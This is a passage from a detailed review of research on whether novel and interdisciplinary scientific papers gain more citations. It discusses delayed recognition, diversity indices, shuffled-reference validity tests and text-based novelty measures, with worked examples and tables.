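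When the researchers repeated the risk analysis by field, they found higher dispersion for novel papers in the life sciences, physical sciences and engineering but not in the social sciences or the humanities, possibly because the Web of Science covers those subjects poorly. When they added a version of the atypicality measure to the same regressions, atypical combinations were associated with a smaller increase in dispersion than new combinations were. The papers with tail novelty in Uzzi and colleagues' study may therefore not have been as risky as the highly novel papers of 2001.

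### Recognition over fifteen years

At first, highly novel papers were no more likely than papers with no new pair to be among the most cited. Wang and colleagues identified the top 1% most cited papers in each field separately for every citation window from 1 to 15 years, with the one-year window covering only 2001. They did the same for citations from the paper's home field and for citations from other fields. The table compares highly novel papers with papers that had no new pair, using odds calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

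| Citation window | Odds of top 1%, all citations | Home field only | Other fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 27% lower | 34% lower | no clear difference |
| 2 years | 25% lower | 40% lower | no clear difference |
| 3 years | no clear difference | 30% lower | 40% higher |
| 4 years | 15% higher | 18% lower | 48% higher |
| 6 years | 26% higher | 16% lower | 67% higher |
| 10 years | 43% higher | no clear difference | 88% higher |
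| 15 years | 57% higher | no clear difference | 95% higher |

Highly novel papers would look less likely than average to be hits in an evaluation that counted two years of citations, but much more likely in one that counted ten. Moderately novel papers took even longer to gain recognition. They were less likely to be hits in every citation window up to four years, and clearly more likely only from the ninth year.

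Novel papers' eventual citation advantage comes entirely from other fields. After 15 years, highly novel papers were no more likely than others to be highly cited within their own field, and moderately novel papers had about 10% lower odds of this. Highly novel papers were cited in 19% more fields than other papers with the same number of citations. They also had 26% higher odds of being cited by a later paper that became highly cited, so some of their influence may come through later work that built on them.

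In a 2016 draft of the article, Wang and colleagues describe a case in which recognition took much longer than four years. In 2004, Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann put a tissue slicer inside the chamber of an electron microscope. The microscope images the surface of a block of tissue, the slicer shaves off a thin layer, and the microscope images the surface underneath. Both devices already existed, but together they could automatically produce a stack of aligned images detailed enough to trace individual nerve fibres. Their paper was in the top 1% of its field for novelty because of nine new pairs, all involving the same reference to *Nature Materials*. It did not enter the top 1% by citations until 2012 in biology and 2013 in biochemistry.

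Bibliometricians call papers that go unnoticed for years and then attract many citations "sleeping beauties", a term from a 2004 article by Anthony van Raan. To measure how long a paper sleeps, researchers often use the beauty coefficient. They draw a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its peak year, and add up how far the actual counts fall below the line:

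*B* = sum, from year 0 to the peak year, of (line − actual citations) ÷ max(1, actual citations)

Suppose a paper receives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 citations in its first five years. The line runs through 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so *B* is 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. A paper that receives 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 citations is never below the line, so its *B* is 0. The division gives more weight to years with very few citations.

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Delayed Recognition of Novel Ideas*, calculated this coefficient for 733,648 physics papers from 1892 to 2011 and measured novelty by atypical combinations. Novel papers made up 59.15% of the papers with highly delayed recognition, but only 38.44% of those recognised immediately. This is consistent with the delay that Wang and colleagues found, although Tao, Liu and colleagues studied only one discipline and used a different measure of novelty. These percentages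 are not the share of novel papers that are sleeping beauties, which would be more useful to a funder deciding how long to wait.

Two other conclusions by Tao and colleagues are harder to accept. They write that most high-impact research faces delayed recognition, but by their own count only 33.42% of highly cited papers had a significant delay. They also report that papers with few citations rarely show a delay, but the coefficient makes this nearly inevitable, since the citation curve of a paper that peaks at two citations can never fall far below the line. For the same reason, novel papers might have higher coefficients partly because they have higher peaks. The researchers included citation counts in their regressions to deal with such problems, but their short conference paper reports only the simple comparisons.

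Tao and colleagues also found that moderately novel papers were more likely to have a high impact than the most novel ones, whereas Wang and colleagues found the largest gains among the most novel papers. The two studies used different measures. Tao and colleagues looked for atypical pairs, while Wang and colleagues looked for new ones. Tao and colleagues also measured impact by predicting each paper's lifetime citations rather than counting them.

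### Resistance or slow diffusion?

One explanation for the delay is resistance from scientists who have built their careers on an established approach. They may ignore or dispute work that departs from it until the evidence accumulates or a younger generation takes over. The delay could also occur without such resistance, because researchers mostly read within their own field. News of a paper therefore takes time to reach people in other fields, where a novel paper has more of its potential readers. Citations from other fields arrive later for every kind of paper. In the 2001 sample, the average paper received fewer citations a year from other fields than from its home field for the first seven years, and more after that.

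Wang and colleagues conclude that the overall delay in recognising novel papers combines slow recognition in their home field, slow recognition in other fields and the usual lag between fields. In the home field, novel papers had 40% lower odds of becoming a hit after two years and did not catch up until about the eighth. Slow diffusion between fields would not explain that early disadvantage. In other fields, their advantage took three years to appear and then kept growing, so resistance in the home field cannot explain all of the delay.

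But a citation deficit in a paper's home field is not necessarily a sign of resistance, since citation counts don't distinguish readers who reject a paper from those who haven't yet worked out how to use it. A cell biologist may have no objection to a paper that is half about psychiatry and still find little in it to use. Or she may be interested but need time to learn the unfamiliar half or build the equipment. A lasting lack of interest would explain why the moderately novel papers never caught up in their home field. It fits the highly novel papers less well, since their deficit disappeared.

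Journals may also contribute to the delay. Highly novel papers appeared in journals whose impact factors were 17% lower than those of the journals that published comparable papers. For moderately novel papers, the difference was about 10%. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations in a given year to the papers it published in the previous two years. Highly novel papers do worst on citations in this period, so an editor who wants to raise the impact factor has a reason to avoid them. Authors may also expect rejection and submit their novel work elsewhere, and in either case the paper starts out with fewer readers.

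To test this, Wang and colleagues separated the journals in the top tenth of each field by impact factor from the rest. In the leading journals, the coefficients imply that highly novel papers had about 32% lower odds of being a hit after two years but about 32% higher odds after 15, so publication in a prestigious journal did not prevent the delay. In the other journals, highly novel papers were never clearly less likely to be hits. Their odds were similar to those of other papers in the first year, 67% higher by the third, and more than twice as high by the fifteenth. This pattern would be expected if good novel papers ended up in lesser journals more often than equally good conventional ones, but confirming that would require the journals' submission records.

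A simple difference in quality would not explain why novel papers had fewer hits than others in the first two years but more after 15. Wang and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, however, and novel papers could start slowly and finish ahead if they included both more weak papers and more excellent but difficult ones. The study also covered papers from a single year. Highly novel papers took four years to overtake the others, but this may differ for papers from other years.

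## Does interdisciplinary work fare the same way?

Papers that draw on several disciplines do well to some extent, as might be expected, since highly novel papers get their eventual citation advantage from readers in other fields. Papers that combine distant disciplines also gain recognition slowly, and the citation counts of scientists who write them vary more from paper to paper. But the average citation gains are small, and studies disagree about which kinds of interdisciplinarity bring them. Scientists who do this work also publish fewer papers.

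### Variety, balance and disparity

Most studies measure a paper's interdisciplinarity from its references. They assign each cited journal to subject categories, such as cell biology or economics, and then describe the mix. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the references are spread across them, and disparity is how far apart the categories are. Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D’Este (2015), in *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?*, calculate balance and disparity like this:

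balance = −(sum of *p* × ln *p*) ÷ ln *n*

disparity = average distance between two cited categories

Here *n* is the number of categories and *p* is each category's share of the references. The distance between two categories is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their citation patterns.

Suppose eight of a paper's ten references are in cell biology, one is in biochemistry and one is in economics. Cell biology and biochemistry are 0.2 apart, and economics is 0.9 from both. The variety is 3. The balance is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ÷ ln 3, or 0.58. The disparity is (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9) ÷ 3, or 0.67.

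Many researchers combine all three into the Rao–Stirling index. For each pair of categories, they multiply the two shares by the distance between the categories, then add up the results, counting each pair in both orders. The table shows how the numbers change if the same paper spreads its references more evenly, or if it replaces economics with genetics, assumed to be at a distance of 0.2 from both other fields.

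| Ten references | Variety | Balance | Disparity | Rao–Stirling index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cell biology, 1 biochemistry, 1 economics | 3 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 4 cell biology, 3 biochemistry, 3 economics | 3 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 8 cell biology, 1 biochemistry, 1 genetics | 3 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

A study that only counts categories would treat these papers as equally interdisciplinary.

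All of these measures assume that authors use what they cite. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) graded how deeply articles engage with the sources they cite, across about 35,000 article-source pairs. Engagement was low in 64.1% of the pairs and high in just over 2%. The lone economics reference in the example could easily be a passing mention.

### Do distant combinations earn more citations?

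Larivière, Haustein and Börner (2015), in *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact*, found that papers citing more distant subdisciplines together tended to be cited more. They studied 9.2 million papers from 2000 to 2012 that cited at least two of 554 subdisciplines. For each pair of subdisciplines that at least 30 papers had cited together, they compared those papers' citations with the average for all papers citing either subdiscipline in the same year. They then sorted the pairs into ten groups by distance on a map of science. The relative citation rate rose with each group, from 1.26 (26% above average) for the nearest pairs to 1.72 for the most distant. Only 3.3% of the pairs failed to beat the average for either subdiscipline.

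Yegros-Yegros and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about distance. They examined 62,408 articles from 2005 in cell biology, electrical engineering, food science, and atomic, molecular and chemical physics, and counted citations over five years. For a paper with average citations for its field, their coefficients imply that one standard deviation more variety goes with about 17% more citations, while the same increase in balance goes with about 9% fewer and in disparity with about 5% fewer. The Rao–Stirling index had no clear association with citations, presumably because these associations offset one another.

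Variety also helped only up to a point. According to the coefficients, citations peak when a paper cites about 18 categories. The average paper cites eight or nine, so most papers were below the peak. For balance and disparity, most papers were already past the peak. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues conclude that "proximal" interdisciplinarity, which borrows a little from several neighbouring fields, brings more citations, while "distal" interdisciplinarity, which takes a substantial share of its sources from distant fields, does not. They can't tell whether distal papers fail more often or whether readers are slow to appreciate them.

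Much of the conflict probably comes from the unit of analysis. Larivière and colleagues average over pairs of subdisciplines, and a paper counts toward every pair it cites. A paper that cites three subdisciplines counts toward 3 pairs, and one that cites ten counts toward 45. Papers with high variety therefore dominate the averages, and the same study found that these papers are generally cited more. Those citing a single subdiscipline had a relative citation rate of 0.66, while those citing five or more had rates above 1. If distant pairs occur mostly in papers that cite many subdisciplines, some of the apparent benefit of distance is a benefit of variety, or just of a long reference list.

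Larivière and colleagues also did not adjust for the number of authors or other features of the papers. In the data of Yegros-Yegros and colleagues, the raw correlation between disparity and citations was also slightly positive, and became negative only after such adjustments.

The studies also treat occasional references differently. For Larivière and colleagues, a single economics reference links economics with every other subdiscipline in the paper's reference list. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues would give the same paper a low balance, which they associate with more citations. So the two studies may partly agree about papers that have a clear home discipline and one distant source. This is close to the mix of conventionality and tail novelty that had the highest hit rate in the study by Uzzi and colleagues.

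Differences between fields explain less of the disagreement. Larivière and colleagues found that distant pairs had a higher citation rate than near ones, by 31% in electrical engineering and computer science and by 22% in mathematics and physics. These areas overlap with two of the four fields in the other study, where disparity generally went with fewer citations. The size of the advantage did vary widely by field, however. Distant pairs had twice the citation rate of near ones in the humanities, but almost the same rate in the medical specialties. Citation habits may account for some of this, because a humanities paper that cites medicine can attract readers from a field where researchers cite more.

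### Recognition after three years and after thirteen

Disparity can be associated with more or fewer citations depending on how long citations are counted. Wang, Thijs and Glänzel (2015), in *Interdisciplinarity and Impact*, followed 646,669 articles published in 2001, the publication year also used in the study of new journal pairs. They compared papers from the same journal and adjusted for international collaboration and the number of authors, pages and references. The table shows the difference in citations associated with an increase of one standard deviation.

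| Increase in | Citations after 3 years | Citations after 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | 1.30% fewer | 1.48% more |
| Balance | no clear difference | 2.45% fewer |
| Disparity | 2.37% fewer | 5.77% more |

Papers that combined distant fields thus drew fewer citations than other papers at first but more later, as the highly novel papers did. The five-year window that Yegros-Yegros and colleagues used may have been too short to capture the later gain, as they acknowledge. They also object that Wang, Thijs and Glänzel derived their three measures statistically from overlapping indicators, which makes the measures hard to interpret. The objection is reasonable, but it probably does not explain the different result for disparity. Wang, Thijs and Glänzel also tested the plain average distance between cited categories, which is nearly the same measure that Yegros-Yegros and colleagues used,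 and found that it was also associated with more citations after 13 years.

The disagreement between the two studies about variety is more likely to come from the length of reference lists than from the citation window. Papers with more variety were cited more after five years in one study but less after three in the other, and two years seems a short time for such a change. Papers with more references tend to cite more categories and receive more citations, and the main analysis by Yegros-Yegros and colleagues did not adjust for length. However, their results were largely the same when they added a rough adjustment for very short and very long lists.

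Both studies found that papers drawing evenly on several disciplines received fewer citations, after five years in one sample and after 13 in the other. Late recognition does not seem to be the reason, since Wang, Thijs and Glänzel found that these papers received their citations relatively early and were cited less later. Perhaps it is harder to produce something useful without a home discipline, or perhaps researchers in each discipline see such papers as outside their own field.

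More recent work has not settled the matter. *Prestigious but less interdisciplinary* (2025), an analysis of leading medical journals, cites another recent study in which more interdisciplinary papers gained recognition later but went on attracting citations for longer. This supports the result for disparity. *Advancement of Circular Economy Through Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) looked at authors instead of references, in research on reusing and recycling materials. Papers by teams from several disciplines tended to receive more citations than papers by single-discipline teams of the same size, even after excluding review articles, which attract unusually many citations. But this result covers only one field, and a mixed team can write a paper with ordinary references. *Beyond citation-based metrics*, which measures interdisciplinarity from the meaning of texts, still describes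 the findings on citations as inconsistent and even contradictory.

### Fewer papers, more citations

Studies of papers cannot measure how much effort it takes to write them. *Prominent but Less Productive* (Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, 2015), a draft of an article published in 2017, therefore studies individual scientists. It covers about 32,000 articles by 854 scientists at American university research centres with industry partners, and scores each article with the Rao–Stirling index. The average score was 0.62, compared with about 0.71 for the articles in *Science* and *Nature*.

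The published version of *The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research* (Leahey 2018) found that a scientist whose average interdisciplinarity score was 0.10 higher published 9.6% fewer articles over a career but received 6.2% more citations. The citation figure leaves out the loss from publishing less. Including that loss made the total effect on citations slightly negative in the draft, which has slightly different estimates. On these numbers, interdisciplinary work is a poor strategy for maximizing citations, although a hiring committee might still prefer a few prominent papers to a longer list.

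In the draft, citation counts also varied more among each scientist's more interdisciplinary papers, with an average standard deviation of 30.4, compared with 24.2 for their less interdisciplinary papers. Leahey and colleagues interpret this as more hits and more flops. But as with the study of chemicals, the standard deviation can rise simply because the average does, so the evidence for extra flops is weak.

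The loss of output seems to come from integrating distant fields within a single paper. When Leahey and colleagues counted the categories a scientist cited, ignoring the distances between them, scientists who cited more categories published more. Scientists who worked in several disciplines but kept them in separate papers also published more. The loss was smaller for scientists who kept working with the same collaborators, which suggests that part of it comes from learning to work together. In a survey, scientists reported somewhat poorer communication on interdisciplinary projects, but the comparison covered only 68 papers and the differences were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

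Leahey and colleagues found little evidence for another possible explanation, slow or hostile peer review. Among 711 articles in two journals, the more interdisciplinary ones did not spend longer under review. This is a limited test, because the journals had similar average interdisciplinarity scores (0.64 and 0.59) and the data contained no rejected papers. Among working papers that the scientists had posted online, those that journals eventually published were, if anything, more interdisciplinary than the rest.

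Interviews give a better idea of where the time goes. Leahey and a colleague spoke to 18 humanities scholars who had won fellowships to train in a second discipline. Sixteen described extra mental effort, and 14 said the work took more time. A philosopher learning law found the amount of reading "just bewildering", and a historian spoke of having to learn how to learn in an unfamiliar field. All the scholars already had tenure, so they could take their time. Younger researchers may not have that freedom. In biomedicine, those who start out most interdisciplinary tend to stop publishing sooner. A sample of scientists already established at research centres will miss many of those who left, and may understate the drawbacks of interdisciplinary work.

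### Familiar and new combinations of disciplines

Among the journal pairs from 2001, almost all new combinations crossed disciplines, but fewer than 8% of cross-disciplinary combinations were new. Averages for interdisciplinary papers therefore mostly describe combinations that other researchers have already tried, and they are weak evidence about the rare papers with new combinations.

Papers with the most novel journal pairs are much more likely to become hits, and may also be more likely to fail. Interdisciplinary papers as a group show no comparable effects, and their average gains are a few per cent and depend on the measure. Recognition is slow for both, at least when the disciplines are far apart. The loss of output also depends on the distance between disciplines. It probably affects new combinations too, since nearly all of them cross disciplines, but Leahey and colleagues did not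 measure it separately for new and familiar combinations.

The researchers checked whether interdisciplinary papers gained citations only because they contained atypical combinations. Uzzi gave them his team's measures of conventionality and tail novelty for the papers in their sample. Papers with both features again received more citations, but papers that were more interdisciplinary still had an advantage after the researchers accounted for this.

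## Do the indicators measure novelty?

The indicators measure how unusual a paper's sources are, which is only loosely related to how new its ideas are. Neither of the two main indicators reliably identifies Nobel Prize-winning papers. In physics, the measure based on atypical combinations is nearly the same as a measure of interdisciplinarity, and the one based on new combinations predicts citations no better with real references than with random ones. Measures based on a paper's words do better, and by most of these measures, papers with new ideas still get more citations.

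### Journals as a stand-in for knowledge

Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans argued in 2014 that disciplinary and journal effects confound the results for atypical combinations. The article on tropical cyclones, for example, cites both *Nature* and *Monthly Weather Review*. This pairing counts as atypical because most of what *Nature* publishes has nothing to do with the weather. But a meteorologist who cites *Nature* is probably citing a paper about weather or climate, in which case both references are to meteorology.

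*New and atypical combinations* (Fontana, Iori and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a related problem with new combinations, using the journals *Science* and *Research Policy*. The first paper to cite an economics article from *Science* alongside an article from *Research Policy* makes a new pair. A later paper that cites both journals does not, even if its article from *Science* is on a completely different subject. And when a publisher launches a specialist journal, papers that cite it will make new pairs even if they combine the same subjects as before.

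Differences between disciplines probably don't explain the whole association, since papers with tail novelty also did better when Uzzi and colleagues compared papers within fields. The problem with journals is harder to fix without a better record of what each cited paper is about.

### Shuffling the references of physics papers

Physics has such a record, because until recently physicists labelled their papers with codes from a standard classification. Fontana and colleagues mainly used the level of the classification that has 846 subjects. They recalculated both indicators for 230,854 articles published in eight American Physical Society journals between 1985 and 2005, using subjects in place of journals. Then they shuffled the references and calculated the scores again. A shuffled reference list has no connection with a paper's content, so an indicator that reflects content should give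 different results for real and shuffled lists.

The atypicality measure distinguished real papers from shuffled ones much better than the new-pair measure did. Fontana and colleagues compared the real and shuffled scores using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that don't overlap. It was 0.83 for atypicality and 0.09 for new pairs. About 12% of the real papers made a new pair, compared with 21% of the shuffled ones. The researchers could calculate the new-pair measure properly only for papers from 2005, because it needs 20 years of earlier papers. They conclude that it mainly reflects the structure of the citation network, such as how many references each paper has.

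This comparison is weaker evidence against the new-pair measure than it seems. Most papers score zero with either set of references, so the two distributions could not differ much. With 12% and 21% of papers above zero, the statistic could not have exceeded 0.21. Similar distributions also don't mean that the same papers get the high scores. Reassigning a class's marks at random, for example, would leave their distribution unchanged, but the marks would no longer reflect each student's work.

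The citation test raises a more serious problem. Fontana and colleagues used the real and the shuffled scores to predict how many citations each paper received over ten years. The shuffled score cannot reflect a paper's content, yet its coefficient was 1.26, compared with about 0.22 for the real score. The difference was not statistically significant, and its standard error of 0.63 is too large to show that the two are equal. But the real score did no better than the shuffled one. Fontana and colleagues suggest that the greater spread of citations among highly novel papers could also come from other differences between articles. This criticism matters for funders because much of the evidence that novel work is risky uses this measure.

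There are still reasons not to dismiss the results from 2001. The citation test covered one discipline and one year, and the new-pair measure is very sensitive to how finely one divides knowledge. When Fontana and colleagues used 64 broad subjects instead of 846 narrow ones, no physics paper from 2005 made a new pair. Random scores would also not readily explain why highly novel papers started behind in their home field and later gained readers in others. Broad reference lists might, though, since a paper that cites distant fields can attract readers there even if others have already combined those fields.

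### Novelty or interdisciplinarity?

A different weakness of the atypicality measure is that it overlaps heavily with measures of the distance between the subjects a paper cites. In the physics papers, its correlation was 0.91 with disparity, the average of those distances, and 0.89 with the Rao–Stirling index. The correlations were slightly higher with shuffled references, so the overlap comes from the definitions of the measures and not from the habits of physicists. The atypicality measure is based on a paper's more distant pairs, and a paper with a high average distance will usually have some very distant pairs too. Both measures had the same relationship with citations, which rose with distance up to a point and then fell.

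Some of this agreement could come from the method. Fontana and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure the distance between subjects for both indicators, whereas Uzzi and colleagues compared each pair with its expected count. Using the same distances should raise the correlation. However, Fontana and colleagues report that their results for atypicality did not differ significantly when they compared pairs with shuffled data instead.

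It is less clear how far the overlap extends beyond physics, because the interdisciplinary papers in this sample are those that combine subfields of physics. Across all of science, most journal pairs that cross disciplines are not atypical, so atypicality and interdisciplinarity are not interchangeable everywhere. But a funder who used atypicality to look for new ideas would largely be selecting for breadth, and could miss new ideas from within a single field.

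### Can the indicators identify Nobel-winning papers?

Fontana and colleagues first looked at 19 articles behind eight discoveries that won the Nobel Prize in physics. Six of the articles ranked in the top fifth of papers from their year for atypicality. The number in the top fifth for new combinations was also six, but the other 13 scored zero. The two indicators agreed on only two of the eight discoveries, and no article ranked in the top 1% on either.

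Adding papers that the American Physical Society had chosen as milestones brought the total to 61. On each indicator, 16 of these papers scored in the top fifth, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Five scored in the top fifth on both indicators, compared with about four expected if the two sets of 16 were unrelated. On average, the Nobel and milestone papers did not score significantly higher than other papers on either indicator.

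Both indicators missed the articles by Albert Fert and Peter Grünberg on giant magnetoresistance, a large change in a material's electrical resistance in a magnetic field. The discovery, which led to smaller hard disks with more storage, came from a fairly narrow area of physics, so there is no reason to expect unusual references. Fontana and colleagues argue that novelty depends on both what knowledge a researcher combines and how. Two papers with identical reference lists can contain very different ideas, just as carbon atoms can form diamond or graphite depending on how they bond.

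This is a good argument against treating unusual references as a general measure of novelty, but a weaker one against using them to study recombination, because a discovery can be new without joining distant bodies of knowledge. The Nobel Prize also rewards importance as well as novelty. The Nobel and milestone papers averaged 198 citations, compared with 11 for the whole sample, so they represent very successful novel work and cannot show whether the indicators recognise novel papers that failed.

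### What reviewers and authors say

Asking experts avoids some of these problems. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, describe a 2019 study by Lutz Bornmann and others, who used F1000Prime, a service on which scientists recommended and tagged published papers. The atypicality measure agreed with the experts' judgments of novelty, but the new-pair measure did not. This is the best support for atypicality among the validity tests, and it fits the result for shuffled references. The measure may still capture breadth rather than novelty, since experts too may regard a paper as novel because it brings in material from another field.

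According to Zhao and Zhang, Sotaro Shibayama and others asked scientists to rate how novel their own articles were in theory, phenomenon, method and material. They compared these ratings with the distances in meaning between the titles of the papers each article cited. The ratings were significantly correlated with the distances for theory, phenomenon and material, but apparently not for method. This may be because a paper can introduce a new method while citing only the standard literature on a problem. Scientists are also not neutral judges of how original their own work is.

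A more basic doubt comes from Iman Tahamtan and Bornmann's interviews with researchers who had written landmark papers in scientometrics, the quantitative study of science. The researchers said that the references had played little part in how they arrived at their ideas, and the interviewers concluded that references are not relevant to measuring novelty. Zhao and Zhang caution that there were few interviews. A reference list can also record what knowledge went into a paper even if no cited source prompted the idea. The valproic acid paper, for example, cites work on histone deacetylases because its argument depends on that work, whatever first made the group think of these enzymes.

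### Looking for new words and phrases

An alternative is to measure novelty from a paper's text. Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2025), in *Beyond Citations*, did this for the titles and abstracts of 75.3 million papers published between 1901 and 2023. They recorded the first paper to use each word, such as "transistor", and each noun phrase, such as "polymerase chain reaction". They also recorded the first time two words or two phrases appeared in the same title or abstract. About 7% of papers introduced a new word, 25% a new phrase, and more than 60% a new combination of words.

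To test these measures, they matched 584 Nobel-winning papers with 584 others from the same journal, year and subfield where possible. The table shows how well different models could tell the two groups apart. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen Nobel paper above a randomly chosen comparison paper, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Every model includes basic features such as text length and number of references.

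| Information in the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Basic features only | 0.708 |
| Plus atypical journal combinations | 0.708 |
| Plus new journal combinations | 0.708 |
| Plus new words | 0.720 |
| Plus new combinations of phrases | 0.736 |
| Plus new phrases | 0.764 |
| Plus all the text measures of novelty | 0.775 |

Neither citation-based indicator improved on the basic features. New phrases improved on them moderately, but the model still made many mistakes. One of the new phrases was "giant magnetoresistance", which first appeared in the article by Fert's group that both citation-based indicators had missed. But the text measures failed to identify the papers explaining how cells mark proteins for destruction, work that won the 2004 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

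Arts and colleagues also checked whether the new phrases matched what the Nobel committees had honoured, and found 92% of the phrases in the official prize documents. Such a high share is partly to be expected, because the documents include the laureates' own lectures, and scientists tend to use their own terms.

Literature reviews provided another test because they mainly summarise existing work, so a good measure should rate them as less novel than other papers. The text measures did this for a sample of 34,428 reviews, but both citation-based indicators rated the reviews as more novel than the comparison papers, probably because reviews cite so widely. Studies of novelty often exclude reviews for this reason, but the citation-based indicators could also overrate the novelty of any original article with a broad introduction.

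The new-pair measure did better in a test based on timing. If a paper is ahead of its field, most of the papers similar to it should appear later. Arts and colleagues identified the five most similar papers for each of 11.5 million biomedical articles. Articles with new journal pairs had a larger share of similar papers published after them, as did those with new phrases. For atypicality, the difference was negligible. The two citation-based indicators thus rank differently depending on the test, which is a reason to be wary of any ranking based on one sample.

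Text measures also have problems. A discoverer may describe something without naming it, and the credit goes to whoever coins the term. An old idea can also look novel if it gets a new name. The measures involve some hindsight too, because Arts and colleagues ignored words and phrases that never appeared in a second paper. Wang and colleagues' measure has the same drawback, because it counts a new journal pair only if someone reuses it.

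It is also unclear whether these measures capture recombination. A new phrase often names something new to the literature, such as a particle or a technique, so the success of papers with new phrases is not evidence that combining existing ideas leads to success. New combinations of phrases are a closer measure of recombination, but any paper that introduces a new phrase automatically combines it with all the others in its abstract. In the model with all the text measures, however, new combinations still helped to identify Nobel papers after accounting for new words and phrases, so they seem to add information beyond those measures.

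### Does novelty still predict impact?

Among 37 million papers published up to 2010, those that introduced new words, phrases or combinations received more citations and were more likely to become hits, meaning the top 1% of their subfield and year. The text measures generally predicted hits better than the citation-based indicators did. An exception was a measure of how much a paper's whole abstract differed from that of the most similar earlier paper. Papers that differed more received fewer citations, perhaps because others found them less interesting or because fewer researchers were working on anything similar.

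These results don't separately validate the measures, although researchers sometimes use citations to do so. If researchers choose a novelty measure because it predicts citations, they can't then use it to show that novel papers get more citations. Choosing a measure because it identifies Nobel papers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because Nobel papers are also highly cited.

Studies based on subject terms give a more mixed picture. In medicine and biology, librarians at the US National Library of Medicine assign standard terms to each paper, so researchers can look for unusual pairs without relying on the authors' references or choice of words. Zhao and Zhang describe a measure from 2023 that scores each pair of terms like this:

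novelty of a pair = −ln(actual count ÷ expected count)

If two terms should appear together 20 times by chance but do so only 5 times, the pair scores −ln(5/20), or 1.39. If they appear together 40 times, the pair scores −0.69. A paper's novelty is the average score of all its pairs, so it reflects the whole paper rather than a few unusual pairs. Other indicators represent terms as vectors, lists of numbers that place related terms close together, and count the pairs that are furthest apart. One study of coronavirus papers, for instance, treated the most distant tenth of pairs as novel.

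The 2012 study of medical papers found fewer citations for unusual pairs, but some later work, including a study of wind energy that used authors' keywords, suggests that moderate novelty attracts the most attention. This resembles the finding that papers are more likely to succeed when a minority of their combinations are atypical, although the measures are too different to treat it as a replication.

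Researchers have also begun to use language models to classify what is new about a paper. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3 to identify claims of new theory, new methods and new results in the introductions of 15,322 articles published in *Nature Communications* between 2016 and 2021. About 61% of the articles claimed only new results, and 37% claimed all three. Those claiming only new results received about 19% more citations over five years and had 43% higher odds of being in the top 1% of their field and year.

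The study compares different kinds of novelty, so it doesn't show that less novelty is better. Only 74 articles made no identifiable claim to novelty, and Zhao and colleagues left them out of the comparison. The regressions also adjust for just four broad domains, so some of the difference in citations could come from fields where papers tend to report results alone and receive many citations. This problem affects the figures for the top 1% less because they compare papers from the same field.

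The classification looks doubtful. Only one article in the sample was classified as claiming a new method alone, and just 41 as combining a new method with new results, which seems very few for a journal that publishes so much experimental work. The model may have tended to find either new results alone or every kind of novelty at once. Zhao and colleagues checked it by hand on 50 randomly chosen articles, where it scored 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against missed claims. But a random 50 would contain only about one article from all the rare categories combined. The study also reports 42% more citations for the 41 articles with a new method and new results, a figure that could easily be wrong with so few articles.

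### Projects that never became papers

Every measure so far, whether it uses references or text, applies only to published papers. Including the projects that never led to a paper could reverse the comparison between novel and conventional work. Suppose that scientists start 100 conventional projects and 100 novel ones. The conventional projects lead to 80 papers and 4 hits, and the novel ones to 40 papers and 3 hits. The hit rate per paper is 5% for conventional work and 7.5% for novel work, but the hit rate per project is 4% for conventional work and 3% for novel work. A study of citation records would find a higher hit rate for novel work, although a funder would have got more hits from the conventional projects.

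Some failed attempts at novel research appear in the records as conventional papers. A group may try to combine two fields, find that the unfamiliar half doesn't work, and publish the rest. If that paper attracts few citations, it lowers the average for conventional work. Better measures of novelty in papers would not fix this. A funder could learn more by scoring proposals for novelty when they arrive and following every project it supports, including those that never lead to a paper.

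### Citations as a measure of value

Nearly all the results also depend on citations, which are a poor record of influence. Arts and colleagues mention a survey of 9,000 academics in 15 fields, which found that more than half of the papers respondents had cited had only a minor or very minor influence on them. Authors also cite to lend authority to a claim or because convention requires it. A paper that draws on many fields may receive many citations of this kind.

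Citations can also miss influence, especially for pioneering work. Arts and colleagues followed 10,000 new phrases through later papers. Fewer than 1% of the papers that used one of these phrases cited the paper that had introduced it, compared with 0.02% of similar papers that did not use the phrase. Among papers published within five years of the original, the share was about 6.5%. Researchers tend to cite recent work on their own problem, so as an idea spreads more widely, a smaller share of the credit goes to its source.

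Counting how often others reuse a phrase avoids this, and it was the best single measure for identifying Nobel papers, with a score of 0.794. But phrases can spread because a subject is fashionable. Reuse also still measures scientists' attention, and the valproic acid paper received attention without much benefit to patients. A funder who cares about patients would need to measure their health directly, and large studies of citation records contain no health data.

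## Who makes the combinations that succeed?

Two large studies seem to give opposite answers. In one, papers were most likely to become hits when their authors came from a distant discipline. In the other, researchers who moved far from their earlier work were much less likely than usual to write a hit. The studies measure distance differently, and the second has better evidence about what happens to people who move. Research on teams suggests that newcomers do best alongside people who already know the field, but most of it measures the papers' novelty rather than their success.

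### Predicting what scientists will combine next

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, treat a paper as surprising if a good statistical model would not have predicted it. They fitted their model to 19.9 million biomedical articles, 541,448 physics articles and 6.5 million US patents. For each article they recorded its contents (the subject terms that librarians or authors assigned) and its contexts (the journals it cites). They scored each paper's whole set of terms or journals at once, rather than in pairs.

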